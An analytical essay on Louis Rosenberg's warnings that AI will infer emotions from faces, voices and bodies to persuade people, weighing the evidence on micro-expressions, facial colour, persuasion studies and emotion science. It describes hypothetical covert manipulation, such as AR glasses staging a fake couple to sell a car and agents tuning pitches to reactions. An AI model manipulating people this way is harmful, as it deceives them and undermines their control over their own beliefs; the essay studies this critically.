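# Louis Rosenberg on AI That Reads Emotions from Faces and Voices

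## Who Rosenberg is and what he argues

Louis Rosenberg is a computer scientist and entrepreneur who built one of the earliest augmented reality systems in the 1990s and later founded the company Unanimous AI. Augmented reality adds computer-generated objects to a person's view of the real world, usually through glasses or a headset. In papers, essays and a short film, Rosenberg has warned that AI systems will infer people's emotions from their faces, voices, eyes and bodies, and that companies will use the results to persuade them. He calls this risk the AI Manipulation Problem, in which an AI influences a person, senses the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats the process.

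Rosenberg writes about conversational agents, which are AI systems that talk with people. In *Conversational Agents*, he divides them into chatbots that exchange text, voice bots that speak, and virtual spokespersons that appear as avatars. A virtual spokesperson, as he uses the term, also speaks for a third party, such as an advertiser. That party has an influence objective, meaning whatever it wants the person to buy, believe or do. Rosenberg considers the encounter unequal because the AI can read the person's emotions, while the person learns nothing true from the AI's smile or tone of voice. He calls this emotional asymmetry.

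### From virtual objects to conversational advertising

Rosenberg came to the subject as an augmented reality engineer. From 1991 to 1994 he worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory on Virtual Fixtures, which he describes as the first interactive augmented reality system. In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg (2026) describes what he learned from that work about when people accept a virtual object as real. A hiker who plants a walking stick in mud feels the pressure in the hand but perceives soft ground at the far end of the stick. This is called distal attribution, because the brain assigns the sensation to something outside the body. People perceive virtual objects this way only when sight, sound and touch agree, and in the Virtual Fixtures studies a lag of only 70 milliseconds between them could spoil the effect. Sharp graphics mattered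 much less. A room feels as real in dim light as in bright light, but it stops feeling real if a person's leg passes through the table.

This finding still shapes his warning. If consistency matters more than picture quality, then a simulated person who reacts sensibly to the surroundings may pass for a real one. Rosenberg expects that consistency to come from AI that processes what the wearer sees and hears.

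Rosenberg founded the virtual reality company Immersion Corporation in 1993, the augmented reality company Outland Research in 2004, and Unanimous AI in 2014. He reports more than 300 patents. In a patent application from the Outland years, he proposed a version of the practice he now wants to stop.

In *Methods and Apparatus for Conversational Advertising*, which he first filed in provisional form in June 2005, Rosenberg (2006) addresses the problem that television sponsors paid for commercials but could not tell whether anybody watched them. Viewers left the room or skipped ahead on a recorder. He proposed an automated agent that holds a sales conversation with the viewer and rewards participation. The more the viewer takes part, the more reward units they earn to spend on media content.

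The scheme therefore needed a way to measure the viewer's participation. The software could count the viewer's words and questions, and check that answers made sense (accepting "green" but not "yes" as a favourite car colour). With a camera, it could also detect a smile at the agent's joke, a nod in reply to a question, or a glance towards the picture under discussion. It could record in the viewer's profile which character, accent, tone or conversational strategy kept them talking longest, and use it more often afterwards.

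The 2006 design differs from the agents Rosenberg now fears. Its viewer earns a reward for listening and, in some versions, can break off the conversation, while the agents may hide both the sponsor and the sales pitch. But both keep a record of what works on each person, and Rosenberg's position on conversational advertising as a whole has hardened. Writing in January 2026 for a collection of essays on human resilience, he first asked that agents disclose when they speak for a sponsor, then added that it would be better if conversational advertising were "outlawed entirely" (Rosenberg, 2026).

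### Recognising an expression and inferring an emotion

If the software in that patent application detects a smile in the camera image just after the joke, it has performed expression recognition, which means classifying a visible or audible signal. If it then concluded that the viewer was amused, or had come to like the car, it would be performing emotion inference, which means concluding from signals what a person feels. That conclusion can be false even when the classification is correct, because people also smile out of politeness, embarrassment or habit. The 2006 design required only the classification, since it counted a smile at the right moment as participation, whatever the viewer felt.

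Physiological signals such as heart rate, breathing, pupil size and skin conductance (how easily the skin carries a current, which changes with sweat) raise the same difficulty. A watch can measure a racing pulse quite accurately, but the cause could be fear or a flight of stairs. Rosenberg also often refers to micro-expressions, which are involuntary facial movements that usually last less than half a second. A camera might catch one that everyone in the room missed, but its meaning would be just as uncertain.

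Rosenberg uses "reading" emotions to describe both jobs and seldom separates them, so it is worth asking, for each claim, which job he has evidence for.

### How the warning developed

Rosenberg's interest in manipulation predates the current generation of AI. In *Writings*, he lists a 2010 short film about human manipulation, *Lab Rats*, and a 2016 essay, *AI isn't Just About Intelligence, but Manipulating Humanity*.

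Rosenberg's 2022 conference paper, *Regulation of the Metaverse*, is about shared virtual worlds that people enter through headsets, for which "metaverse" was then the fashionable name. A headset that tracks its wearer's eyes and face can also record the wearer's reactions. Rosenberg still cites the paper when he asks for limits on emotional profiling, which is storing a person's emotional reactions over time to predict how they will respond.

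After ChatGPT appeared, Rosenberg turned his attention from headsets to conversations with AI. In *The Manipulation Problem*, a short paper for a workshop at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, Rosenberg (2023) argued that software could now talk to people, watch for hesitation and change its approach, as a good salesperson does. He compared targeted campaigns on social media to buckshot fired at broad groups, and conversational agents to "heat seeking missiles". Some people thought chatbots were harmless because they only exchanged text. He replied that the industry was already moving to live voice and lifelike faces. Others objected that human salespeople also read emotions and adjust their tactics. He answered that AI would probably do it far more perceptively, and would remember what had worked on each person.

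A few weeks later he put the idea on film in *Privacy Lost* (Rosenberg, 2023), a short of under three minutes that he wrote and Peter Stoel and Robert Berger directed. It shows a husband, a wife and their young son at a restaurant table, all wearing augmented reality glasses. According to PR Newswire's *PRIVACY LOST* (2023), the glasses turn the restaurant into a beachfront café while software processes the family's emotions in real time. The parents quarrel, and the glasses expose feelings they had kept to themselves. An AI server takes the order, and each family member sees a different version of it, designed to suit that person. It reads their faces as it talks and sells each of them more than they meant to buy. An animated teddy bear coaxes the boy into a purchase.

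The film is fiction made to persuade policymakers, and its glasses never misread anyone, so it assumes the accuracy that is in dispute. One reviewer, in PhoneArena's *Privacy Lost is a propaganda-style short film about what AR could be* (2023), noted that the nearest real product, Google Glass, had just been cancelled, and was also sceptical that glasses could track emotions accurately. By the end of 2024, Rosenberg recounts, Meta had put AI models that process images and sound into its Ray-Ban smart glasses, and Google had announced glasses and headsets with Samsung. These developments weaken the reviewer's objection about hardware, but they don't resolve the doubt about accuracy.

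In late 2025 Rosenberg returned to the theme in *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*, a VentureBeat essay aimed mainly at people who dismiss AI progress as hype. He wrote that many of them take comfort in thinking emotional intelligence will remain a human strength, but he thinks it may turn out to be a weakness. He predicted that AI will probably soon read emotions faster and more accurately than any human, using micro-expressions, voice, posture, gaze and even breathing. Meanwhile, he argued, people will keep responding to artificial faces by reflex, because for millions of years every face that responded to them was human.

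Rosenberg makes the argument most fully in the chapter on augmented reality, which IntechOpen published in 2025 and he posted online in January 2026. It focuses on wearable devices. He expects people to wear AI-powered glasses and earbuds all day and receive whispered advice from them, and he thinks augmented reality devices could replace the mobile phone as people's main link to the digital world within five years. Such an assistant would detect where its owner was and what the owner was looking at, and could also monitor how the owner reacted.

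Rosenberg states that idea most sharply in his January 2026 essay, where he says AI will be "a prosthetic we wear". He considers a bicycle a tool because it amplifies the rider's effort and leaves the rider to steer. A wearable AI also influences its user through a feedback loop, in which a system measures the effect of its last action and uses the measurement to choose the next, as a thermostat does with the heating. He argues that once a person is inside such a loop, nobody can say for certain whether the user, the AI or the company behind it is steering. He made the same case in the VentureBeat article *What if the real risk of AI isn't deepfakes but daily whispers*.

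### The argument in five steps

Rosenberg nowhere numbers his premises. Put together from these works, the argument runs as follows:

1. **Capture.** Devices pick up signals from people's faces, voices, eyes and bodies.
2. **Inference.** AI infers people's emotions from those signals better than other people can.
3. **Adjustment.** A conversational agent can use the result to adjust its persuasion in real time.
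4. **Asymmetry.** The person cannot read the agent in return.
5. **Restriction.** Regulators should therefore restrict the practice.

He mixes present fact and forecast, sometimes within a paragraph, and the mixture differs from one premise to the next.

Rosenberg writes in the chapter that many immersive devices already track facial expressions, eye motion, posture and vital signs "to determine a user's real-time ...". He is therefore claiming that these devices are used to infer emotion, as well as to record physical signals. He predicts that this tracking will spread into ordinary life. In 2023 he thought conversational systems would "likely" use webcams to follow people's faces and pupils, and in 2025 he expected assistants in phones and glasses to monitor emotional reactions throughout the day.

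Rosenberg's claims about inference are less clear. In the workshop paper he predicts that AI systems will be more perceptive than human salespeople, then supports the prediction with examples in the present tense. He writes that AI can detect micro-expressions too subtle for human observers, and can read faint changes in facial colour and pupil size to assess emotions. Detecting a micro-expression is expression recognition, and even superhuman skill at it would not show that a machine knows what the person feels. In the chapter he claims more directly that an OpenAI model can already assess a user's emotional state from facial expression, but not that it does so better than people. He calls the model "o4" but presumably means GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced in May 2024 and which is the subject of the news report in his references. He makes the comparison with people outright in his late 2025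 essay for VentureBeat, but only as something that will be true "soon". The superiority in premise 2 was therefore a forecast in 2023 and remained one more than two years later.

Adjustment is already possible, but its use is still to come. Rosenberg wrote in 2023 that companies could now design and deploy agents that pursue influence objectives through feedback, and in the chapter he calls a loop that responds to facial and bodily reactions feasible. He does not name a company in either work that runs such a loop on people's emotions. Adjustment also depends less on the inference premise than his presentation suggests. The agent in his patent application could have dropped a line of talk that drew no smiles and kept one that did, without inferring what the viewer felt. A cruder version of premise 3 would therefore survive even if emotion inference turned out to be poor.

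The asymmetry premise differs in that it depends on how designers make avatars and hardly at all on future progress. Rosenberg wrote in 2025, in the present tense, "We can't read AI at all". His reason is that the developer or the software chooses the avatar's expression for its effect, so the expression is no evidence of an inner state. He does not need to show that AI has no inner life, and in the same essay he allows that nobody knows whether AI systems will develop drives of their own. A human salesperson can fake a smile too, but their real feelings may still show, and a customer has had a lifetime's practice at noticing them.

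Rosenberg's recommendation of restriction does not follow from premises 1 to 4 alone; it also requires a judgement about what is worth protecting. In 2023 his answer was epistemic agency, a person's control over his or her own beliefs; in later essays he speaks more broadly of human agency. Someone could share that value and still ask why the law should forbid software to do what it lets any car dealer do. Rosenberg replies that a platform can keep track of what worked on each customer across every conversation, and that AI will perceive more than any dealer could. The second reply depends heavily on the forecast in premise 2.

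## What AI can read from a face, a voice and a body

In his 2023 workshop paper, Rosenberg forecasts that AI will read people better than a human salesperson can. To support this, he cites an engineering paper on micro-expressions, an experiment on the colour of the face, and an essay about advertising in virtual reality. All three are too old to show what today's software can do, but we can use them to check how much support he had when he made the claim. The engineering paper and the experiment also show what researchers in this field count as a correct answer.

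### What the sensors capture

A phone or laptop camera captures the whole face of the person in front of it. A virtual reality headset covers much of the face, but manufacturers can fit it with sensors that track the wearer's gaze, pupils, facial movements and heart rate. Smart glasses like Meta's Ray-Bans have an outward-facing camera, which films the people the wearer meets but not the wearer's face. An assistant in such glasses would have to judge the wearer mostly by voice, unless the maker added inward-facing sensors. Watches and some earbuds measure the pulse through the skin.

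*The Body-Algorithm-Emotion Loop* (2026), a paper about an art installation, describes the stages in which software often labels faces. A trained model first recognises facial muscle movements in the image, using a researchers' code in which unit 6 is a raised cheek and unit 12 is a lip corner pulled up. It then outputs an emotion label with a confidence score, choosing from six categories that the psychologist Paul Ekman considered universal: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. The system measures only muscle movements, and names the emotion from a list that its designers chose beforehand.

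Emotion scores can look more informative than they are. In 2005, emotion recognition software rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026). The figures add up to 100 because the software divided its confidence among its categories. The article also mentions a Canon subsidiary that in 2020 fitted its Beijing office with doors that opened when somebody grinned. The doors only had to recognize the expression, so they worked whether or not the person was happy.

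### Micro-expressions

Rosenberg cites *Towards Reading Hidden Emotions* by Li, Hong and colleagues (2015) for the claim that AI can detect micro-expressions too subtle for people to notice. A journal published the final version of the paper in 2018.

The team worked mainly with its own dataset, SMIC. To make it, the researchers filmed 20 volunteers watching film clips that provoke strong emotions and told them to keep a straight face. Anyone whose feelings showed would have to fill in a very long, boring questionnaire. Sixteen of the 20 still showed micro-expressions, and the researchers sorted the 164 in the dataset into positive, negative and surprise. A second dataset, CASME II, holds 247 micro-expressions from 26 people.

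The software exaggerates the small movements in each clip, makes all clips the same length and measures how edges of light and dark shift across the face. A classifier then picks one of the three classes. For its main results, the team tested the classifier only on people whose clips were not in the training data.

Li and colleagues tested two tasks, one much harder than the other. In the easier task, the software received clips already cut to contain exactly one micro-expression each. In the harder one, it first had to find the micro-expressions in longer videos. Fifteen people tried each task after reading a definition and seeing three examples.

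| Task | Software | People (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Classify a micro-expression in a pre-cut clip | 81.69% | 72.11% |
| Find it in a longer video, then classify it | 42.42% | 49.74% |

The software outscored the average person on the pre-cut clips, where guessing would score about 33%. There were only 71 clips, so its lead was about seven. The comparison also slightly favors the software, because the team tried many settings and reported the best result, on the set of recordings where the software did best. On the other three sets, it scored 67% or 68%.

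On the longer videos, the software did slightly worse than people. It found 75% of the micro-expressions and classified 57% of those correctly, so it both found and correctly classified 42% of the total. It also raised many false alarms, mostly by mistaking blinks for micro-expressions. Blinks are hard to screen out because about half of the micro-expressions began at the same moment as a blink. The false alarm rate was 23% for the software and 7% for people, but the team counted video frames for the software and separate mistakes for people, so the size of the gap means little.

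A conversational agent would face the harder task, because nobody would cut video of a customer's face into clips for it. That task also matches Rosenberg's word, "detect", and in his source the software did it about as well as untrained people. In fairness to Rosenberg, Li and colleagues write in their introduction, citing earlier work by Ekman, that untrained people barely beat chance at recognising micro-expressions, but their own volunteers did much better.

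Spotting was still the weak point five years later. *Micro-expression spotting* (2020) cites an evaluation of a system that did both spotting and recognition, in which recognition stayed below 55%. These scores don't show the limits of current systems. Li and colleagues used image measurements that engineers had designed by hand, and they ended by proposing to try deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's AI.

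Better software would still depend on the same labels, though. The team assumed that a slip during a film revealed the emotion the film had aroused, and kept a label only if it also fitted what the volunteer reported afterwards. It merged sadness, disgust and fear into "negative", partly because people may feel several of them at once. A system could score 100% on such data without being able to tell a frightened customer from a disgusted one. The volunteers also sat facing the camera with nobody to talk to, and Li and colleagues asked for new recordings of people interacting.

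### Facial colour

Rosenberg bases his claim about faint changes in complexion on a 2018 paper by Benitez-Quiroz, Srinivasan and Martinez, *Facial color is an efficient mechanism to visually transmit emotion*. They proposed that blood flow colours the face differently in different emotions.

Researchers photographed 184 people making 18 facial expressions, including mixtures such as "happily disgusted". They divided each face into 126 small areas, removed differences in brightness, and recorded each area's colour and how much it varied. Using only these colour measurements, a simple classifier identified the right expression 50.15% of the time, against 5.5% for guessing. It correctly distinguished positive from negative expressions 92.93% of the time. On a separate set of spontaneous expressions in five categories, its accuracy was 95.53%.

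In the test on people, the researchers tinted photographs of neutral faces with the colours of six emotions and asked twenty volunteers to name the emotion from the tint alone. The volunteers were right 32.92% of the time, compared with 16.67% for guessing. They correctly identified whether the emotion was positive or negative 72.9% of the time.

The software scored higher than the volunteers, but their tests were too different to compare. The software analysed the colours of faces that were making expressions, while the volunteers looked at tinted pictures of expressionless faces.

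A more basic problem with Rosenberg's use of this study is that the researchers set out to show that people can see and interpret these colours. If a car dealer can also see a customer flush, the flush is not an example of something only AI perceives. A camera may well measure it more exactly, and the scores offer slight evidence of that, but the experiment wasn't designed to find out. It also used still images, whereas Rosenberg writes about reading complexion in real time. Most of the photographs show people posing an expression on request, so the "correct" answer for those is the posed expression, whatever the person felt.

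The university's press release made the results sound stronger. In Ohio State News' *At first blush you look happy or sad or angry*, people identify feelings from colour "up to" 75% of the time and software up to 90%, far above the scores on the tests with many choices. Other researchers have been more doubtful. In *Red color facilitates the detection of facial anger*, reddening a face had less effect than making an angry expression 5% more intense, which the paper describes as hard to reconcile with the idea that colour conveys emotion efficiently by itself. *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* suggests that people may use colour only to guess whether a feeling is good or bad, with the flushed cheeks of a happy face as the strongest cue. This fits the results above, where both people and software were far better at telling positive from negative than at naming the emotion.

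### Pupils and gaze

On pupils, Rosenberg cites *The Problems with Immersive Advertising*, an October 2021 essay by Brittan Heller, a human rights lawyer, and Avi Bar-Zeev, an engineer who helped start Microsoft's HoloLens headset. It mentions pupils once, in a sentence about sensors that could gather emotional responses for advertisers from involuntary reactions "like pupil dilation or skin moisture". The essay is informed opinion about where the industry was heading. Heller and Bar-Zeev ran no experiment and offer no evidence that software can tell an emotion from a pupil.

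Pupils also widen in dim light and during hard mental work. Even when emotion is the cause, a wide pupil mainly shows that the person is stirred up, which can happen with either fear or delight.

Gaze is more straightforward, because an eye tracker records where a person looks and for how long, and a seller can use that without any theory of emotion. Heller and Bar-Zeev point out that some headsets need eye tracking to work at all, so wearers may be unable to refuse it or may not know about it. Their essay supports Rosenberg's claim about capturing such data better than his claim about inferring emotions from it. They also predict that advertisers will learn a person's preferences, including sexual attraction, from such reactions within hours or minutes, but they report no test of that either.

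### Voice, heart rate and breathing

An agent that talks with people needs a microphone anyway, so the voice is the easiest signal to capture. Software can measure its pitch, loudness, speed and pauses, and transcribe the words. Rosenberg predicts that agents will analyse "vocal inflections for emotive content", but in that passage he cites no study of how well this works. Voices, like faces, are hard to interpret because they change for reasons other than emotion. People also raise their voices to be heard in a noisy restaurant, for example.

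Rosenberg added breathing to his list in 2025, and devices that track the body are coming. *This sticker reads emotions (even the ones you try to hide)* (DeGeurin, 2025) describes a stretchy patch from Penn State University, about the size of a plaster, that picks up small bodily changes to predict how the wearer feels. A sensor on the skin can detect signals that a camera across the room would miss, but people would have to agree to wear it.

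How well such signals predict feelings depends a lot on the test. *Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning efforts* describes a competition in which 12 research groups modelled the same recordings of 30 volunteers. The volunteers watched videos chosen to bring on fear, boredom, relaxation or amusement, and the data track what they felt from moment to moment and how their bodies responded. Results from separate projects are hard to compare, and researchers may reach opposite conclusions about emotion just because they approached the question differently, so the organisers varied how the groups trained and tested their models. An accuracy figure from one laboratory is therefore a poor guide to how well a watch would work in ordinary life, where a pulse can race for many more reasons than it can while someone sits watching a video.

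### The OpenAI model

The OpenAI model that Rosenberg credits with assessing emotional states, presumably GPT-4o, can do so in a limited sense. At its launch, a presenter pointed a phone at his own smiling face and asked the model what he was feeling. It replied that he seemed happy and cheerful. A broad smile is about the easiest expression to read. The demonstration shows that a general-purpose model will name a mood when shown a face, but not how often it would be right, and it is weak evidence about later models.

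Rosenberg's case is stronger in one respect for models that take in pictures, speech and text together than for the earlier classifiers, because these models can use a person's face along with what the person has just said and what is going on around them. The classifier in the micro-expression study had only a few frames of a face and three possible answers.

### Does an expression reveal a feeling?

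The main objection to emotion inference concerns how people express emotion more than how well software works. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings and challenged the common assumption that one can readily infer a person's emotional state from facial movements. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett explained in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* that people scowl in only about 25% of the episodes in which they are angry. When angry, they may also cry, smile or gasp, and they sometimes scowl when they aren't angry. Barrett's co-authors included Aleix Martinez, who also led the study of facial colour that Rosenberg cites.

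Barrett and other colleagues published another paper on the subject in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026. According to a summary on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), they examined machine learning studies from two opposing camps. One camp holds that emotions are built into the brain and have universal expressions. The other, to which Barrett belongs, holds that the brain constructs each emotion, and the way it shows, from context and past experience. Scientists had hoped machine learning would settle the dispute, but Barrett and her colleagues concluded that it had not, because the models only reproduced the assumptions and examples researchers had put into them. In Western studies, according to the paper, people scowl in 35% of angry episodes, somewhat higher than the 2019 figure.

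In the micro-expression study, for example, the researchers assumed when they labelled the clips that any slip during a sad film meant a negative feeling, so their classifier's results could not have shown otherwise. Barrett's group has made a similar case with brain data. In *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025) reanalysed a study that had matched brain patterns to 34 emotion categories. When they built fewer assumptions into the analysis, the matches disappeared and they found large differences between individuals instead.

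Researchers on the other side point to hundreds of studies in which smiles, frowns and similar expressions appear to be universal, and to Darwin's argument that such expressions evolved, according to Scientific American. The results on facial colour also support them, since a classifier that beats chance so clearly must have found some regularity. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, an online essay, takes a position in between. It argues that Barrett and Ekman have each been fighting a caricature. Barrett opposes the idea that each everyday emotion word matches one inborn program, and Ekman opposes the idea that expressions are pure convention.

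This middle position seems the most useful for judging Rosenberg's claims. A scowl can be evidence of anger without proving it, and the question is then how strong that evidence is.

### How much a scowl tells

The 35% figure is the share of angry episodes in which people scowl. To judge whether a scowling person is angry, an observer needs the share of scowls that come from anger, which also depends on how often people are angry and how often they scowl for other reasons. *What's Not Written on Your Face*, a news item about the 2019 review, appears to confuse the two shares when it reports that a scowl indicates anger only 30% of the time.

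An example with partly invented rates shows the difference. Suppose that a person is angry in 10% of moments, scowls in 35% of the angry ones and scowls in 5% of all the others. Out of 1,000 moments, 100 are angry and 35 of those bring a scowl. The remaining 900 bring another 45. That makes 80 scowls, of which 35 come from anger:

0.035 / (0.035 + 0.045) = 0.035 / 0.080 ≈ 44%

Software that detected scowls perfectly and labeled each one as anger would be wrong more often than right, and it would miss 65 of the 100 angry moments. Still, a scowl raises the probability of anger from 10% to 44%, which is a lot to learn from one glance. A persuader also may not need the correct label.

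Changing the invented rates shows why both critics and defenders of emotion recognition want more than a face. Context can change the starting odds. If the person has just been insulted, so that the chance of anger was already 50%, the same scowl raises it to about 88%. Personal history also matters. If the person scowls in 30% of the moments when they are not angry, a scowl leaves the chance of anger at only 11%. The 2026 paper recommends adding context. Barrett and her colleagues think AI would become more reliable if it took account of voice, words and context, and if researchers tested the same varied data under rival theories.

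In the micro-expression study, training the classifier on other clips of the same person raised its score on CASME II from 67% to 78%, though the gain was just over one point on the recordings that gave its best results. Some of the improvement may come from clips of the same person resembling each other in ways that have nothing to do with emotion. Still, Rosenberg expects companies to keep this kind of record on each customer, so his forecast looks more plausible for an agent that has dealt with someone for a year than for a camera filming a stranger.

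Barrett's objection also applies to human observers. At the trial of Melissa Lucio, whom a Texas court sentenced to death in 2008, a Texas Ranger testified that her lowered head and averted eyes meant guilt. The scientific case against reading guilt from a face helped stop her execution in 2022, InternetUA reports, though an appeal court refused this year to overturn the conviction. Rosenberg's argument requires only that AI read emotions better than people do, and if people are this unreliable, an AI that often errs might still do so. Testing this would require giving a person and an AI the same face, conversation and knowledge of the individual, then checking both readings against what that individual felt, which none of his three sources does.

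## How emotional signals could make an AI more persuasive

Rosenberg takes his comparison between AI and a thermostat from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system towards a goal. A thermostat compares the temperature in the house with the set temperature and adjusts the heating to reduce the difference.

### The four-step loop

The four steps of the AI Manipulation Problem (influence, sense, adjust and repeat) form a loop of this kind, though Rosenberg notes in his workshop paper that people would simply call them a conversation. Each part of the heating system has a counterpart:

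| Part of the loop | Heating | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (the goal) | Chosen temperature | Influence objective |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Camera and microphone |
| Controller | Thermostat | Conversational agent |
| System | House | Person |

The agent's parts do connect like those of a heating system, but a person is much harder to control than the temperature of a house. A thermometer measures exactly what the householder wants to change. A sponsor wants a sale or a new belief, but the camera records only a smile or a glance, so the agent has to guess how close it is to the goal. It is also harder to choose what to do next. Heat will warm a cold house, but an agent with a doubtful customer could offer a discount, quote a statistic or change the subject, and the wrong choice might lose the sale. Rosenberg accepts that a controller may need to be far more complex than a thermostat,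 and gives the software in self-driving cars as an example.

### The coffeehouse

Rosenberg's main example, in his chapter on augmented reality, is a man in a coffeehouse wearing AI-powered glasses. He is thinking of buying a car, and a carmaker has paid the company behind the glasses for the right to target him. Because the glasses track his gaze, the software can add a lifelike couple to the next table while he is looking elsewhere. The couple chat about nothing in particular, loudly enough for him to overhear.

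The software then waits for signs that he is listening, such as a glance over or a slight smile when one of the couple says something funny. Once he is paying attention, they start discussing how happy they are with their new car. He never speaks, but they adjust the conversation to his reactions. If he seems more focused when they mention the engine, they talk about performance, and if his attention fades when they get to the sound system, they drop it.

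Like the agent in Rosenberg's patent application, the software can do much of this without inferring emotions. It needs data on where the listener looked, when he smiled and what the couple were saying at the time. An earlier version of the story, in *The Metaverse as an AI-mediated Tool of Targeted Persuasion* (Rosenberg, 2023), relies more on his body's reactions. The couple dwell on horsepower if his pupils widen, and avoid self-driving features if his blood pressure rises. But either reaction could mean delight or alarm, and the signals alone wouldn't be enough to determine which reaction favored the carmaker.

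The example also adds a disguise to the feedback loop. The man believes the couple are real customers, which would probably make their praise more convincing even if the glasses had no sensors pointed at him.

### Does the agent need to know what a person feels?

The carmaker wants to know which topic makes the man more likely to buy. A signal that goes along with being persuaded would be enough for that, even if nobody could tell whether he felt amused, curious or envious.

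In *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, the philosopher Lydia Farina points out that someone who can't recognise emotions accurately may be unable to tell whether an attempt at manipulation has worked. But she argues that manipulation remains possible even if software recognises emotions only some of the time, as long as it can link them to behaviour.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025 by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, describes a persuasion system that uses no emotion labels. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 political conversations to predict how much each reply would change the other person's belief. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 percentage points to an average opinion shift of 7.3 points on open-source models,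 and 0.63 points to a shift of 9.8 on the leading commercial models.

That system worked only from text. A company could train a similar one on text and video, and it would learn which facial movements went along with persuasion. Barrett's objection that a scowl often doesn't mean anger would apply less to such a system, because it would never need to identify anger. The objection would still matter somewhat, because if people who make the same face react differently to a sales pitch, the face won't predict persuasion very well either.

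A weak signal can still be useful if the agent gets many readings. Suppose an agent is choosing between two tactics, and its sensor is right 60% of the time about which works better on this person. The agent takes 25 independent readings and goes with the majority. It will choose correctly whenever at least 13 are right, and the chance of that is:

P(13 or more right) = Σ C(25, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(25−k), for k from 13 to 25, ≈ 0.85

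With 25 readings, a sensor not much better than a coin toss leads to the right choice about 85% of the time, provided its errors are independent. Twenty-five pictures taken in one second all show the same smile, so they count as roughly one reading. The conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study averaged seven turns, so collecting 25 separate reactions might take three or four conversations.

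Averaging doesn't help if the sensor misreads a person the same way every time, as it might with someone who smiles when uncomfortable. If the sensor is always right about 60% of people and always wrong about the other 40%, 25 readings are no better than one. In a less extreme case, it might be right 70% of the time for four people in five, and only 20% of the time for the fifth. Its average is still 60%, but 25 readings now give the right choice about 79% of the time, and no number of readings can raise that above 80%. For the fifth person, more readings only increase the agent's confidence in the wrong answer. To correct this, the agent would need data on outcomes, such as what the person went on to buy. This makes Rosenberg's worry about long-term records more serious, since a company that has both a customer's reactions and their purchases could learn how that customer's smiles relate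 to what they buy.

Even choosing the right tactic for each person may not make an AI much more persuasive. Suppose there are two tactics, each of which works better on half the population, and the better one shifts a person's opinion by 9 points and the worse one by 8. Choosing at random shifts opinions by an average of 8.5 points, and choosing correctly 85% of the time raises that to about 8.85. If the two tactics instead shift opinions by 11.5 and 5.5 points, the same accuracy raises the average from 8.5 to 10.6. The danger of the loop depends heavily on how much people differ in what persuades them.

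### Emotional asymmetry

Rosenberg's point about emotional asymmetry is that the AI can read the customer, but the customer can't learn anything true from the avatar's expression. A human seller who is lying may look away or hesitate, but an avatar would do so only if its software made it.

The company can also design the face to persuade. Rosenberg cites Stanford research in which experimenters blended a viewer's own features into a political candidate's face. He reports that viewers did not notice the blending but were 20% more likely to vote for the candidate.

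An avatar differs from earlier sellers whom customers couldn't read, such as the writer of a sales letter, because it has a face that seems readable. A customer who knows that a carmaker runs the avatar could in principle ignore its smile, as people do with actors in advertisements, but Rosenberg doubts that people will manage this because they respond to faces by reflex.

He lists six other asymmetries: the AI knows the person's background (familiarity), remembers what worked on them (continuity), has far more facts at hand (information), knows more persuasive tactics (strategic), may soon reason better than they do (intelligence), and may seem so clever that they defer to it (authority).

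### The salesperson objection

Rosenberg first responded to the objection that human salespeople also read their customers. He argued that AI has better perception and memory, and he expects developers to train it in sales tactics and psychology. His later paper, *Conversational Agents And the Ethical Risks of Human Manipulation*, cites a 2024 preprint on an experiment in which people who debated GPT-4 had 81.7% higher odds of moving closer to their opponent's view than people who debated humans.

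The published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), puts the figure at 81.2%. In the study, 900 people debated questions such as whether pupils should wear school uniforms, each typing for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. In some debates the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

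Rosenberg leaves out several details of this result. The figure applies only to GPT-4 with those facts, and means that GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties. Without the facts, its odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human opponents who received the facts did no better than those who didn't.

Rosenberg could answer that an AI with personal data is exactly what he fears. But in *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (September 2026) corrected a calculation error in their finding that GPT-4 did significantly better with the personal facts than without them. The P value is 0.07, not 0.04, and they now say that this comparison cannot establish that personalization helped.

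Hackenburg and colleagues' study in *Science* was much larger, with 76,977 participants. They gave chatbots people's starting opinions and reasons and, in some versions, also trained models on demographic and political details. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no version added more than one point. Telling the chatbot to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive. A review by the marketing researchers Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz is more favourable to personalization. According to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), the common theme of the research is that individualized messages do better than generic ones. These findings are compatible if the advantage is usually small.

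Neither result shows what emotional signals would add, because a person's reactions change during a conversation, unlike their age and politics. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with a chatbot was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. This fits Rosenberg's view that interaction matters, but the chatbot can also say more in a conversation.

Much of AI's persuasive advantage over people comes from saying more. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched AI against ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. The debaters took about 95 seconds to type a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294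 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had since received extra coaching.

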